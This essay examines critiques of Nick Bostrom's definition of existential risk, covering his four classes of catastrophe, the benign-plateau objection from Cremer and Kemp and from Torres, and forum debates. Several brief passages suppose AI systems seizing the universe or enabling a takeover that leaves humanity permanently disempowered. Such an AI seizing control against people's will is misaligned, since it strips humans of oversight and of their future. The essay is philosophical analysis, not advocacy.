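# Criticisms of Defining Existential Risk by the Loss of a Technologically Advanced Future

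## How Bostrom's definition works

An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to humanity's whole future. The plainest case is extinction: a large asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered disease might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard meaning in 2002 and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also included futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. His definition and its close relatives are still the most popular ones in existential risk studies, the small academic field that has grown up around the idea. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports a total of 1,046 citations for the two papers that contain his definition.

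Critics have persistently objected to the wider half of the definition. Judging what humanity could have achieved requires a view about what is worth achieving, and Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes uses technology as the measure. He puts a civilisation that survives but never gets close to the most advanced technology possible into the same category as one that dies out. Critics complain that the category then includes both atrocious and benign outcomes, and that it depends on a vision of the future that few people share. Whether they are right depends heavily on Bostrom's exact wording.

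### The wording in 2002 and 2013

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself. Because the definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity", the end of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Our descendants might change so much that biologists no longer called them *Homo sapiens*, but intelligent life from Earth would have continued.

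The 2002 paper explains "potential", the harder word, mostly through "posthumanity", Bostrom's term for a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer than we do and have much greater physical and intellectual capacities. The idea comes from transhumanism, the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable. Of the paper's four types of existential disaster, only sudden extinction is defined without reference to posthumanity.

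In a longer 2013 article, Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". He included "premature" because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. A civilisation that lasted until then would have realised a good part of its potential, and Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that such an ending should not count. "Desirable" is also new in the headline definition, which now requires the loss of potential for development worth having rather than for development of any kind.

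Bostrom's larger change was to replace posthumanity with technological maturity, which means having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. This concept assumes less, because it specifies what a civilisation can do and leaves open what its members are like. A technologically mature society could presumably turn itself into a posthuman one, but the definition does not require it to.

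Both versions require permanence. In 2002 Bostrom classed a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as an endurable disaster, along with a worldwide dark age that eventually ended. The philosopher Emile Torres thinks this requirement is too strict. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Torres points out that a collapse that crippled civilisation for billions of years and then ended would not qualify. That is literally true, but reading "permanent" as "for nearly all the time available" would preserve nearly all of what Bostrom wanted.

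### The four classes

The 2013 article sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, which one can reconstruct by first asking whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity.

Bostrom uses the term human extinction for the case where everyone dies before humanity reaches technological maturity. One of his examples from 2002 is a virus that a terrorist or lunatic designs to have high mortality and a long latency, so that it infects most of the world before anyone notices.

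In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It may collapse without recovering, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or plateau. For example, a religious or ecological movement could come to govern the whole world, halt technological progress, and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom mentions Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known story of this type. In 2002 he also listed "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world turns out to be too difficult, and he remarked in a note that nobody's activities could properly be said to cause it. He thought futures of this sort much less probable than sudden extinction and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking. A stagnant future could also be long, peaceful and good to live in, and such a future can be called a "benign plateau".

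Humanity may also reach technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, which Bostrom calls flawed realisation. Suppose engineers copy a person's mind onto a computer, and the copy repeatedly makes itself more intelligent until nobody can stop it. If it is selfish, it may arrange the world to suit itself and shut everyone else out. The world would then have all the technology but very little of the good that the technology could have done.

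The last class, subsequent ruination, covers civilisations that reach technological maturity with good prospects but later lose them. For example, a civilisation that had spread across many galaxies might meet a hostile one with better weapons and, over a very long time, lose to it.

Every class involves technological maturity. Extinction counts as premature if it comes before maturity, a stagnant civilisation never reaches maturity, a flawed one reaches it badly, and a ruined one reaches it well but cannot keep it. Humanity can therefore escape existential catastrophe only by becoming technologically mature in a tolerable manner and avoiding ruin afterwards. Bostrom does not put it this way, but it follows from his classification, and critics base much of their case on it.

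### Scope and severity

Bostrom also locates existential risks on a grid, with the number of people affected on one axis and the harm to each person on the other. The 2002 version has six cells.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

A 2008 version of the grid, from a book that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, adds a column for imperceptible harms and a row for harms that continue across generations. In 2013 Bostrom added "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. He also renamed the worst column "crushing", which covers harms that cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. In this version, an existential risk is one that is both pan-generational and crushing.

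This test fits extinction and permanent tyranny well enough, but it fits the benign plateau badly. People on the plateau may live as well as anyone alive today, or better, so their quality of life has not fallen in the ordinary sense. To put them in the crushing column, one has to measure the reduction from the life they might have had with mature technology. The 2002 paper had a different test, under which a disaster is terminal if it radically reduces the victims' potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". By that test, a contented population with modest aspirations has suffered nothing terminal. The grid and the four classes are supposed to pick out the same thing, but it is hard to see that they do in this case.

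Critics have found other faults in the grid. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, observes that "personal", "local" and "global" describe extent in space while "transgenerational" describes extent in time, so a survivable mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants fits no cell. This is a fair criticism of the diagram, and Torres fixes the problem by giving time its own axis. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects on moral grounds that the grid puts genocide in a lesser category because it strikes one people and not the whole species. Bostrom has a partial answer, since he places genocide in his worst column and writes that calling a global disaster endurable does not mean it is acceptable. But he weakens this answer a few paragraphs later by describing the world wars and the great plagues as "mere ripples on the surface of the great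 sea of life".

### What is at stake, and maxipok

Bostrom's numbers help explain that remark. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at any one time, there could be 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. His larger estimate assumes that our descendants settle the reachable universe and that most of their minds run on computers instead of in brains. This gives a lower bound of 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Cremer and Kemp cite a figure of 10^58 from another of his works. The two estimates in the 2013 article differ by a factor of 10^36, all of which comes from space settlement and machine minds. The larger one therefore also assumes that simulated people have experiences and that those experiences count as much as a biological person's.

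Bostrom's argument works even if these futures are unlikely, because he reasons with expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On the smaller estimate of 10^16 lives, an action that cuts the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) has an expected gain of a hundred million lives. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but added that even 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention, given the stakes.

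Whether 10^16 unlived lives count as a loss depends on one's ethics. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, including that of people who would exist only if we act to create them, so a total utilitarian can count those lives directly as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is then terrible for those who die in it, but the unlived lives do not add to the loss, because nothing can be worse for people who never exist. Numbers of this kind are also the usual basis for strong longtermism, the view that in many important choices the best option is the one with the best expected effects on the far future.

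The smaller estimate, 10^16 lives, assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, and they do not have to be technologically mature. They could be living on a benign plateau. If 10^16 ordinary lives were the most we could hope for, extinction would lose nearly all of them and stagnation might lose none, so it would be odd to put the two in the same category. Grouping them makes sense only if the future could hold something like 10^52 lives, beside which 10^16 is close to nothing, or lives so much better than ours that their quality makes up the difference.

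Bostrom uses the size of the stakes to support a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one without existential catastrophe. He distinguishes this from maximin, which recommends the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction will always remain, the worst case is always extinction, so maximin recommends whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it compares actions by their probability of an okay outcome, not by their worst case.

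Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, useful for helping people to set priorities, because there are moral aims other than preventing existential catastrophe. He repeats this restriction in 2013, so criticisms of maxipok as a complete moral theory address a position he has disowned. But the rule still relies on the definition to determine what counts as an existential catastrophe, and it does not rank these catastrophes by severity. An action that lowered the probability of extinction by one percentage point while raising the probability of a benign plateau by the same amount would make no difference under maxipok.

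### Is it a definition in terms of technological utopia?

Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom as holding that an existential catastrophe is, at its core, a failure to reach a stable state of technological maturity and keep it for as long as physics allows. They place him in what they call the techno-utopian approach, a mix of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism that they find in the field's founding texts. At one point they wrongly give "a failure to attain technological maturity" as the original definition. Neither of Bostrom's main definitions contains that phrase, and his 2002 paper refers to posthumanity instead. "Loss of a technological utopia" is the critics' interpretation of his definition and has to be argued for.

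Under Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe, humanity can avoid catastrophe only by reaching technological maturity. He put this more bluntly in 2002, arguing that since a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil". In 2013 he wrote that to rule out for ever any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp quote this sentence against him, though the word "may" makes the claim tentative. The emphasis on technology fits the field's early outlook. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) describe its first wave as built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

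Other parts of Bostrom's texts do not fit this reading. His category of flawed realisation covers futures that reach technological maturity but are still catastrophes, so he cannot think that maturity is enough. Cremer and Kemp say that he counts as failure "anything but the full exploration of possible options" and the full use of available matter. But he requires a drastic loss of potential or a dismally flawed result, and a civilisation that did well with half its galaxy would have suffered neither. He also calls the outcomes he wants "okay", which suggests that they need not be utopian.

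In 2002, Bostrom admits that we cannot tell which posthuman futures are disasters unless we know what is "desirable", and he does not claim to know. He considers the view that a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. On that view, a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of us would have died by then. He calls this a profound problem about value and leaves it open. He applies the same test to extinction, saying that if it really were better not to exist, a collective decision to stop reproducing should not count as an existential disaster.

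If extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe were it desirable, then neither should desirable stagnation. If a benign plateau were the best future open to us, staying on it would destroy no potential for desirable development. By the 2013 headline definition, it would therefore not be an existential catastrophe, even if the four classes imply otherwise. The definition supports those classes only with the further claim that most of the development worth having comes after technological maturity. Bostrom's reasons for this claim are that mature technology could support enormous numbers of long and good lives, and that it would keep options open while we find out what is worth wanting. The claim may well be true, but it is a claim about value, and one can accept the definition without accepting it. The critics are right that the classification relies on a substantive vision of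 the future, but wrong to locate that vision in the wording of the definition.

### Where the objection came from

Torres published the first essay on the problem on 21 January 2015, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which also publishes the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where Bostrom's 2002 paper had appeared. Torres argued that "potential" is a value-laden word and that transhumanism supplies one of several meanings for it. An anarcho-primitivist might hold that life reaches its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Someone else might measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does, rather than by output. No fact will settle their disagreement. Torres tentatively proposed defining the risk by what happens to the present population or to any future population that we care about, which still requires a value judgement about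 which future populations matter.

Fifteen days later, in the essay on typology, Torres still saw reasons to keep extinction and the worst survivable disasters under one name. Torres's example was a permanent and oppressive world tyranny, not a peaceful plateau. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) was mainly about people who might misuse dangerous technology, but Torres says it also gave separate names to the two halves of Bostrom's definition. Torres's tone later sharpened. In a comment under *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post for the group Convergence Analysis, Torres advertised a new critique of the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" underlying the concept.

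Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the objection its best-known form in a 2021 paper. Cremer then worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They present the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single text has to match in every detail, so it is as hard to attribute to Bostrom as it is to refute by quoting him. They also added an argument about representation to Torres's point about meaning. They argue that researchers who speak for humanity should not base their field on values that, in their view, most people do not hold.

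In the later book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added a list of highlights. The first is that the techno-utopian approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value and not by human extinction. This overstates Bostrom's position, because his 2013 definition mentions premature extinction first. It describes later definitions in terms of expected value much better, and by then philosophers more sympathetic to the concept were also comparing such definitions, including Greaves in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The best-remembered example comes from the 2021 paper, where Cremer and Kemp compare extinction by nuclear war with a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress, and note that Bostrom's category includes both.

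## Why extinction, tyranny and peaceful stagnation share one category

Cremer and Kemp compare a nuclear war with a billion quiet years. The two would be almost completely different to live through, but both are classed as existential risks, the war as human extinction and the quiet years as permanent stagnation. Cremer and Kemp take this to mean that both count as "worst-case outcomes for humanity", and they suspect that many people would refuse to treat them as morally equivalent.

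A peaceful civilisation that stagnated for a billion years would stay in the category however good life became. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explains that he defines extinction and permanent stagnation by "purely descriptive criteria", while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. The criterion for stagnation compares a civilisation's technology with the feasible maximum, regardless of whether its citizens are free or enslaved. In Bostrom's example of a plateau, an oppressive world regime enforces the stagnation. Cremer and Kemp's example in effect removes the regime and keeps the stagnation, which is a fair test because the regime was never part of the criterion.

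They are less careful when they add that a failure to spread beyond Earth would also qualify. Bostrom requires a mature civilisation to have certain capabilities, but says in a note that it need not use them. People who could settle other planets but preferred to stay on Earth would not have stagnated. Their future might still be a flawed realisation, depending on how much value they gave up by staying.

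### The arithmetic that joins them

The plateau is in the same category as extinction because the two would lose almost the same share of humanity's potential. Bostrom's larger estimate of that potential is 10^52 lives. A plateau of 10^16 lives on Earth would realise 10^16 ÷ 10^52 = 10^-36 of it, while extinction now would realise none.

A peaceful plateau would contain 10^16 lives that extinction would prevent, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

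The share stays tiny under much more cautious assumptions. Suppose machines never have experiences, so only biological people count. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could still hold 10^34 years of human life, or 10^32 lives, if one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That makes about 10^16 such planets, and a civilisation that never left Earth would have used one of them, so its share would be 10^-16. Even if the larger estimate of 10^52 lives has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected number is 10^50, and the plateau's share of that is 10^-34.

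It is a separate question whether one should measure by share at all. Someone who rescues a thousand people from a flood does the same amount of good whether the flood threatened two thousand people or two billion. A total utilitarian would agree, and would think the plateau enormously better than extinction. The share matters when choosing between gambles. Suppose extinction is otherwise certain, and we can either secure the plateau or take a 1 in 10^36 chance of the mature future, with extinction if we lose. On these figures, both options have an expected value of 10^16 lives, so someone who considers only expected value should be indifferent between them. Most people would readily choose the plateau.

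A thought experiment that Bostrom quotes in support of his view also suggests that extinction is much worse than peaceful stagnation. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and only the total war would end human history. But people on the benign plateau also have that billion years, so Parfit's reason for thinking extinction much worse than the smaller war is also a reason for thinking it much worse than the plateau. Extinction and the plateau seem close together only if the comparison includes a mature future of 10^52 lives,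 because the gap between that future and the plateau is 10^36 times the gap between the plateau and extinction.

### What "crushing" compares

Bostrom has a second argument for this grouping, based on the severity of the harm rather than the number of lives. He writes that stagnation, flawed realisation and ruination would, like extinction, involve "pan-generational crushing", and he infers that they are comparably serious. But a benign plateau drastically lowers quality of life only in comparison with the lives that mature technology would have made possible.

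Torres noticed a related problem in an earlier version of the scale, where the worst grade of harm was "terminal". A terminal event ordinarily ends something, but Bostrom needed the word to cover events that humanity survives, so he gave it what Torres calls an idiosyncratic definition. The meaning has to be stretched further to include the benign plateau, where lives don't become much worse but fail to become much better.

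There is a good case for this extension. Suppose a world government had permanently banned medical research in 1700. Nobody's health would have declined, and smallpox would have gone on killing children at the usual rate. The ban would still have done terrible harm, but we could see it only by comparing that world with one that had vaccines. Bostrom views present life similarly. He describes the average human life today as often marred by disease, poverty, injustice and biological limitations, which he thinks further progress could partly overcome.

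The medical example is persuasive partly because the people in it are so badly off. Their government stops them from meeting obvious needs. The better life on the plateau is, the less it resembles this example. If people there are healthy, secure and content, they lack things like an extra thousand years of life or a kind of experience that no human has had. These may be great goods, but it is much less obvious that a person without them has a crushed life.

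It is also unclear whose quality of life has gone down. After a few generations, a world that halted technology would contain different couples and different children from a world that did not. The people alive on the plateau ten thousand years from now would never have existed in the mature future, so their lives cannot be worse than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It also applies to children born under the medical ban, so it does not prove that there is no loss. We can still say that other people with better lives could have existed instead, but that compares two populations, and "reduction of quality of life" is a misleading name for the difference between them.

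Bostrom could reply that he measures every existential catastrophe against the future it prevents. He says such catastrophes matter primarily because they destroy the future, not because of any sudden drop in population or average well-being. This standard is consistent and gives a reason to count the plateau as a loss, but it leaves out a difference between the plateau and extinction. Extinction by nuclear war would take away the future and also kill billions of people in the middle of their lives, while the plateau is terrible only in comparison with the future it prevents.

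### Futures worse than extinction

Some existential catastrophes would be far worse than everyone's death. Bostrom wrote that a world remade by a selfish uploaded mind would, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless". In an endnote to the later article, he notes that some theories of value recognise states much worse than death and that his scale could be extended beyond "crushing" to "hellish", but he does not pursue the idea. An existential risk must be at least crushing in severity, so hellish futures fall into the same category as quick extinction and peaceful stagnation.

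The share calculation gives strange results once it includes miserable lives. Suppose, for simplicity, that a good life counts as +1 and a miserable life as −1.

| Future | Total value, in good lives | Share of 10^52 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature civilisation with good lives | 10^52 | 1 |
| Benign plateau on Earth | 10^16 | 10^-36 |
| Extinction now | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent tyranny on Earth with miserable lives | −10^16 | −10^-36 |
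| Mature civilisation with miserable lives | −10^52 | −1 |

Measured as a share of the value that a technologically advanced future could hold, a billion years of peace, a billion years of misery under a tyrant and immediate extinction all come out at almost exactly zero. This method puts peaceful stagnation in the same category as tyranny because it treats everything that could happen on one planet as negligible, including whether the people there are happy.

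A mature civilisation full of miserable minds is as far below extinction in value as the best future is above it. If peaceful stagnation belongs with extinction because both have nearly the same share of the best future's value, then this miserable future belongs with neither. Anyone who uses that arithmetic to defend grouping stagnation with extinction therefore has a reason to remove the miserable future from the category.

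Writers who give special weight to preventing suffering use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. A separate term from "existential risk" is useful because some risks are both, but others are only one. Extinction, for example, is an existential catastrophe that causes no astronomical suffering. A civilisation might also fill many galaxies with happy people while tormenting a vast number of simulated minds. If the happiness greatly outweighed the torment, the civilisation would have realised much of its potential and might not count as an existential catastrophe.

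Preventing extinction and preventing lasting misery can also be different practical priorities. Preventing extinction keeps open every future in which people or their successors survive, including the hellish ones. Someone who cares most about avoiding those futures learns little from a single figure for the total probability of existential catastrophe, because they need to know how much of it is extinction and how much is lasting misery. Bostrom's concept can take account of suffering, and in another endnote he suggests that a mature civilisation which left wild animals to suffer could count as a flawed realisation. But the concept subtracts suffering from the value the future might have contained, so suffering that is small enough relative to that value barely affects the result.

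### The atrocities it leaves out

The category includes a future without victims but excludes most of the worst things people have done to one another. An event must permanently damage the prospects of humanity as a whole, so genocides, world wars and plagues do not qualify if humanity recovers. Against this background, Bostrom remarks that the worst of them are "mere ripples", a phrase critics often quote by itself. In the same passage, he argues that people learned to cope with danger by trial and error, in dealing with wild animals, poisonous food, earthquakes, epidemics and wars. Humanity survived all of these and could adjust afterwards. It would have no such opportunity after an existential catastrophe, so past disasters are a poor guide to what to expect and how to prepare.

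In that setting the remark is more reasonable, and he does call the events tragic for the people immediately affected. But he also claims that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This can be true only if the total is so large that tens of millions of violent deaths make little difference to it. The share calculation uses the same reasoning. If 10^52 lives are at stake, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive are less than 10^-42 of the total.

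Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who wrote *Calamity Theory*, find this standard callous and too high to be useful. In *Endgame Philosophy* they complain that no event in recorded history meets it, and that only an event with no survivors to verify it ever would. In the second claim they overlook half of the definition, since people would survive a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery. They are partly right about verification, though, because those survivors could never be certain that their condition was permanent.

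Schuster and Woods also object to a graph of world population over the last century in Bostrom's 2013 article. Bostrom comments that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on it. *Endgame Philosophy* treats the graph as his supposed proof that these were not existential events. But he uses it to warn readers against imagining an existential catastrophe as slightly worse than the Holocaust, and he adds that even a steep fall in the curve would not capture the main point, the loss of the future. Still, a headcount is a poor measure of how much a disaster destroys. The murder of an entire people of fifty thousand would not visibly move the curve, though it might permanently end a language and a way of life.

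The chapter bases a better argument on this loss. People who commit genocide aim to permanently remove some ways of being human. Schuster and Woods cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature, and conclude that genocide itself fits Bostrom's definition because it permanently constrains humanity's potential. But genocide does not fit, because his definition requires a drastic loss to Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole, and after a genocide the rest of humanity keeps nearly all its prospects.

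But the claim that humanity recovers from a genocide leaves out the people who do not. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Such losses are also hard to set aside on one of the moral views that Bostrom uses to support his position. To show that one need not be a utilitarian to care about existential catastrophe, he quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a network of shared projects that we ought to carry on. Adams counts among these projects people's particular cultural traditions, in all their historic and ethnic diversity. On his view, a successful genocide permanently ends some of the projects that make humanity's future worth protecting.

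Schuster and Woods want the field to pay much more attention to such events. In March 2020 they found 7,166 papers on genocide in the Scopus database and 100 on human extinction, and they accuse existential risk researchers of neglecting the genocide literature. As a complaint about what researchers read, this is reasonable. In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they claim that reducing existential risk makes sense only when one confronts concrete situations of suffering, such as colonialism, racism and economic oppression. Taken literally, this claim would exclude work on an asteroid or an engineered virus that has not yet harmed anyone.

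The exclusion is hardest to accept when nearly everybody dies. A commenter on the forum post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagines a billionaire who seizes control of the Earth with the help of obedient AI systems and kills almost everyone who does not share his ideology. The commenter concedes that humanity's potential would be "technically fulfilled". If the billionaire and his followers then wasted the future, Bostrom could call it a flawed realisation. If they used it well, the murder of nearly eight billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe, but the benign plateau still would, even though nobody is murdered in it.

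### A comfortable future under AI control

In 2025 a similar dispute arose on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Its members often state their "P(doom)", the probability that AI will bring disaster on humanity, but they disagree about what counts as doom. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, describes a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System while AI systems take the rest of the reachable universe, about four billion galaxies. He calls this permanent disempowerment, meaning that humanity survives but permanently loses a notable part of its potential. He thinks many people would not call it doom, although it is "solidly within" Bostrom's definition. Someone could therefore put the probability of doom at 20 per cent and the probability of existential catastrophe at 90 per cent or more without contradicting themselves.

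Life confined to the Solar System could be very comfortable and still be almost a total loss when measured as a share of possible future lives. On the assumptions behind Bostrom's larger estimate of 10^52 lives, a single star could power about 10^25 minds at once for five billion years, which comes to 5 × 10^32 lives of a hundred years. The benign plateau would contain far fewer lives than this, but even 5 × 10^32 is only about 5 × 10^-20 of 10^52.

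A commenter under Nesov's post thought it absurd to lump the loss of resources we do not have with the immediate and violent death of everyone alive. The commenter argued that most people judge the future from the status quo and fear a worse life much more than a missed improvement. A reply disputed this view of the status quo, arguing that humanity is the only intelligent species we know of, that nothing obliges it to give up the galaxies, and that it can count on having a large part of them until somebody builds a superior AI. Another participant doubted this, because orbital debris might block our way into space or people might decide that settling other galaxies costs too much. The reply shows that our prospects are part of our present situation, but it uses "count on" too loosely, since nobody relies on owning distant galaxies in the way that everybody relies on not being killed.

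A more damaging objection is that Nesov may have misread Bostrom's definition, which concerns Earth-originating intelligent life. AI systems that humans built would count as such life. If they filled the galaxies with worthwhile lives, Earth-originating intelligent life would have realised much of its potential, even if humans had only a small part in that future. The commenter who raised this point guessed that most people who find the Solar System future acceptable would change their minds if the AI systems turned everything else into paperclips.

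The objection is right that, under the text as written, Nesov's example is an existential catastrophe only if the AI systems make poor use of what they take. Bostrom gives a case of such poor use, in which unconscious machines replace biological intelligence and build a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy. But although this reading avoids one odd result, it leads to another. AI systems could take almost the whole future from human beings against their will, and this would not be an existential catastrophe as long as they used it well.

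The loss can also be found in individual lives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, argues that the matter around a star can support only so much computation, so people confined to a small part of the universe could never grow to the level of the strongest AI systems. *Levels of Doom* reserves the word "eutopia" for futures in which biological humans who wish to become something more have the resources and freedom to do so, with no hard ceiling. This is close to Bostrom's 2002 test, which asked whether people could live the sort of life they aspire to. By that standard, the Solar System future is a disaster for those who aspire to match a superintelligence. *Levels of Doom* also offers a plausible reason why others are unmoved, which is that many people feel powerless today and are all right, so a future in which they remain powerless does not look much worse to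 them than a good one.

The discussion under Nesov's post also showed that the word "drastic" leaves the threshold unclear. One participant observed that a future realising 1 per cent of humanity's potential would be wonderful by any ordinary standard, yet would probably still qualify as an existential catastrophe. This participant reserves the term for losses of more than about 99.999 per cent. Under that threshold the 1 per cent future no longer counts, but the benign plateau and a future confined to the Solar System still do, because they realise much smaller shares of the potential.

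Another suggestion in the same discussion was to replace shares with a fixed unit, the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and to count a future as extremely poor if it is worth a thousand units or less. If people on the benign plateau lived as well as that happiest billion, its 10^16 lives would be worth ten million units, far above the threshold, while extinction in the near future would leave the total below it. The plateau is therefore in the category because Bostrom measures loss against potential. A definition based on the good that a future contains could exclude the plateau and still include every early extinction.

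### Does the category rank its members?

An obvious defence of Bostrom's definition is that Cremer and Kemp confuse belonging to the same category with being equally bad. Bostrom's text supports this defence. In 2002 he excluded any extinction that was really for the best. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, but allowed that some may be "relatively benign" on some theories of value. He says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. This is inconsistent with the view that all existential catastrophes are equally bad, so the charge of moral equivalence fails.

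However, a category of risks can imply a ranking, unlike a zoological class. The phrase "of comparable seriousness" is Bostrom's own, and he supports it by saying that stagnation and the other survivable classes could involve similarly enormous losses of expected value. He also defines the category by scope and severity, which measure how bad things are, so it is more like the top category of hurricanes than the class of mammals. Hurricanes in the top category may differ greatly in strength, but all of them are stronger than any hurricane in the category below. Bostrom similarly claims that existential risks are more serious than every other kind of risk for any fixed probability.

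If the survivors of Parfit's war, which kills 99 per cent of humanity, rebuild and eventually reach technological maturity in good order, the benign plateau counts as an existential catastrophe and the war does not. Bostrom's ranking then makes a one per cent chance of the plateau more serious than a one per cent chance of some eight billion violent deaths. The defence that members of a category can differ does not apply here, because the war is outside the category. Bostrom calls his scheme rough and says that he is considering a simplified version of one important class of moral theories. In that version, the value of lives adds up, and it does not matter whether a life already exists or is yet to come. The ranking depends on these assumptions, so a critic who rejects them has no reason to accept it.

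A defender might say instead that the comparison is unrealistic, because no plateau could be both permanent and benign. Bostrom argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to stay between the minimum technology it needs to survive and the maximum it could achieve. Over a billion years, someone would surely develop new technology unless they were stopped, and the obvious candidate for stopping them is a regime that could control every mind on Earth. Stagnation would then belong in the same category as extinction because in practice it would mean tyranny.

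This argument has some merit, and it may explain why Bostrom's examples of a plateau are so unattractive. But tyranny is not the only thing that could hold a society back. Bostrom mentions that earlier generations might use up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals. People could live decently without them but be unable to advance much further. The argument also changes the reason for grouping these outcomes together. If plateaus were catastrophic only because of oppression, the definition could require oppression and leave out peaceful plateaus. Bostrom includes peaceful plateaus because they forfeit the benefits of mature technology as surely as a tyranny does.

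## The values behind technological maturity and who holds them

Anyone who says that humanity would forfeit nearly everything by settling into a peaceful technological plateau must have a view about what mature technology would be good for. Cremer and Kemp think that Bostrom and the writers who follow him share such a view, and that few other people do. Whether Bostrom's classification depends on that view is debatable. Several surveys now provide evidence on how many people hold it.

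### Three pillars and an ideal type

Cremer and Kemp describe the three pillars of the techno-utopian approach (transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism) as a chain of beliefs. In this view, a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, largely because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling than ours. Failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe. We therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent that catastrophe, by exceptional actions if necessary.

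Transhumanists think lives in a technologically mature future would be very good, because they hope people will live much longer, be more intelligent and have a greater capacity for pleasure. Total utilitarians think the number of these lives matters too, because they add up the well-being in all of them. Cremer and Kemp complain that this treats people as containers, so that only the amount of well-being matters and not who has it. Strong longtermists make securing this total well-being a priority for action today.

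They concede that not every text endorses every element, which is why they call the approach an ideal type. They compare it to capitalism, since we can recognise some countries as capitalist even though they differ in many ways. An ideal type is a fair way to describe a school of thought, but it works less well as a criticism of a definition, because the definition may depend on only one or two of the pillars. Strong longtermism, for example, is about what we should do. Someone could agree that permanent stagnation would lose almost all the value of the future and still doubt that anybody alive today can affect whether it happens.

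Cremer and Kemp also object that techno-utopia offers pleasurable and often virtual experiences, in which purpose, virtue, love and justice have no central role. This objection is too hasty because, as they note, a total utilitarian can understand well-being as pleasure, the satisfaction of desires or a list of goods that could include love. Bostrom also wrote a book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what could give life meaning once technology had solved our practical problems.

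### Torres and the promise of utopia

Torres makes a stronger charge in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at almost any mental task). Torres writes that an existential risk in everyday speech is a risk of human extinction, but in the "canonical" sense it is anything that would ruin our chances of "a techno-utopian world among the heavens", full of digital posthumans. To describe this world, Torres quotes the phrase "surpassing bliss and delight" from Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which an imagined posthuman describes its life to a present-day human, and cites Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 digital people. Torres calls this utopia a "nonstarter" and concludes that nobody needs to care about existential risk in the canonical sense. Torres treats extinction differently because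 it would kill us, our families and everyone else.

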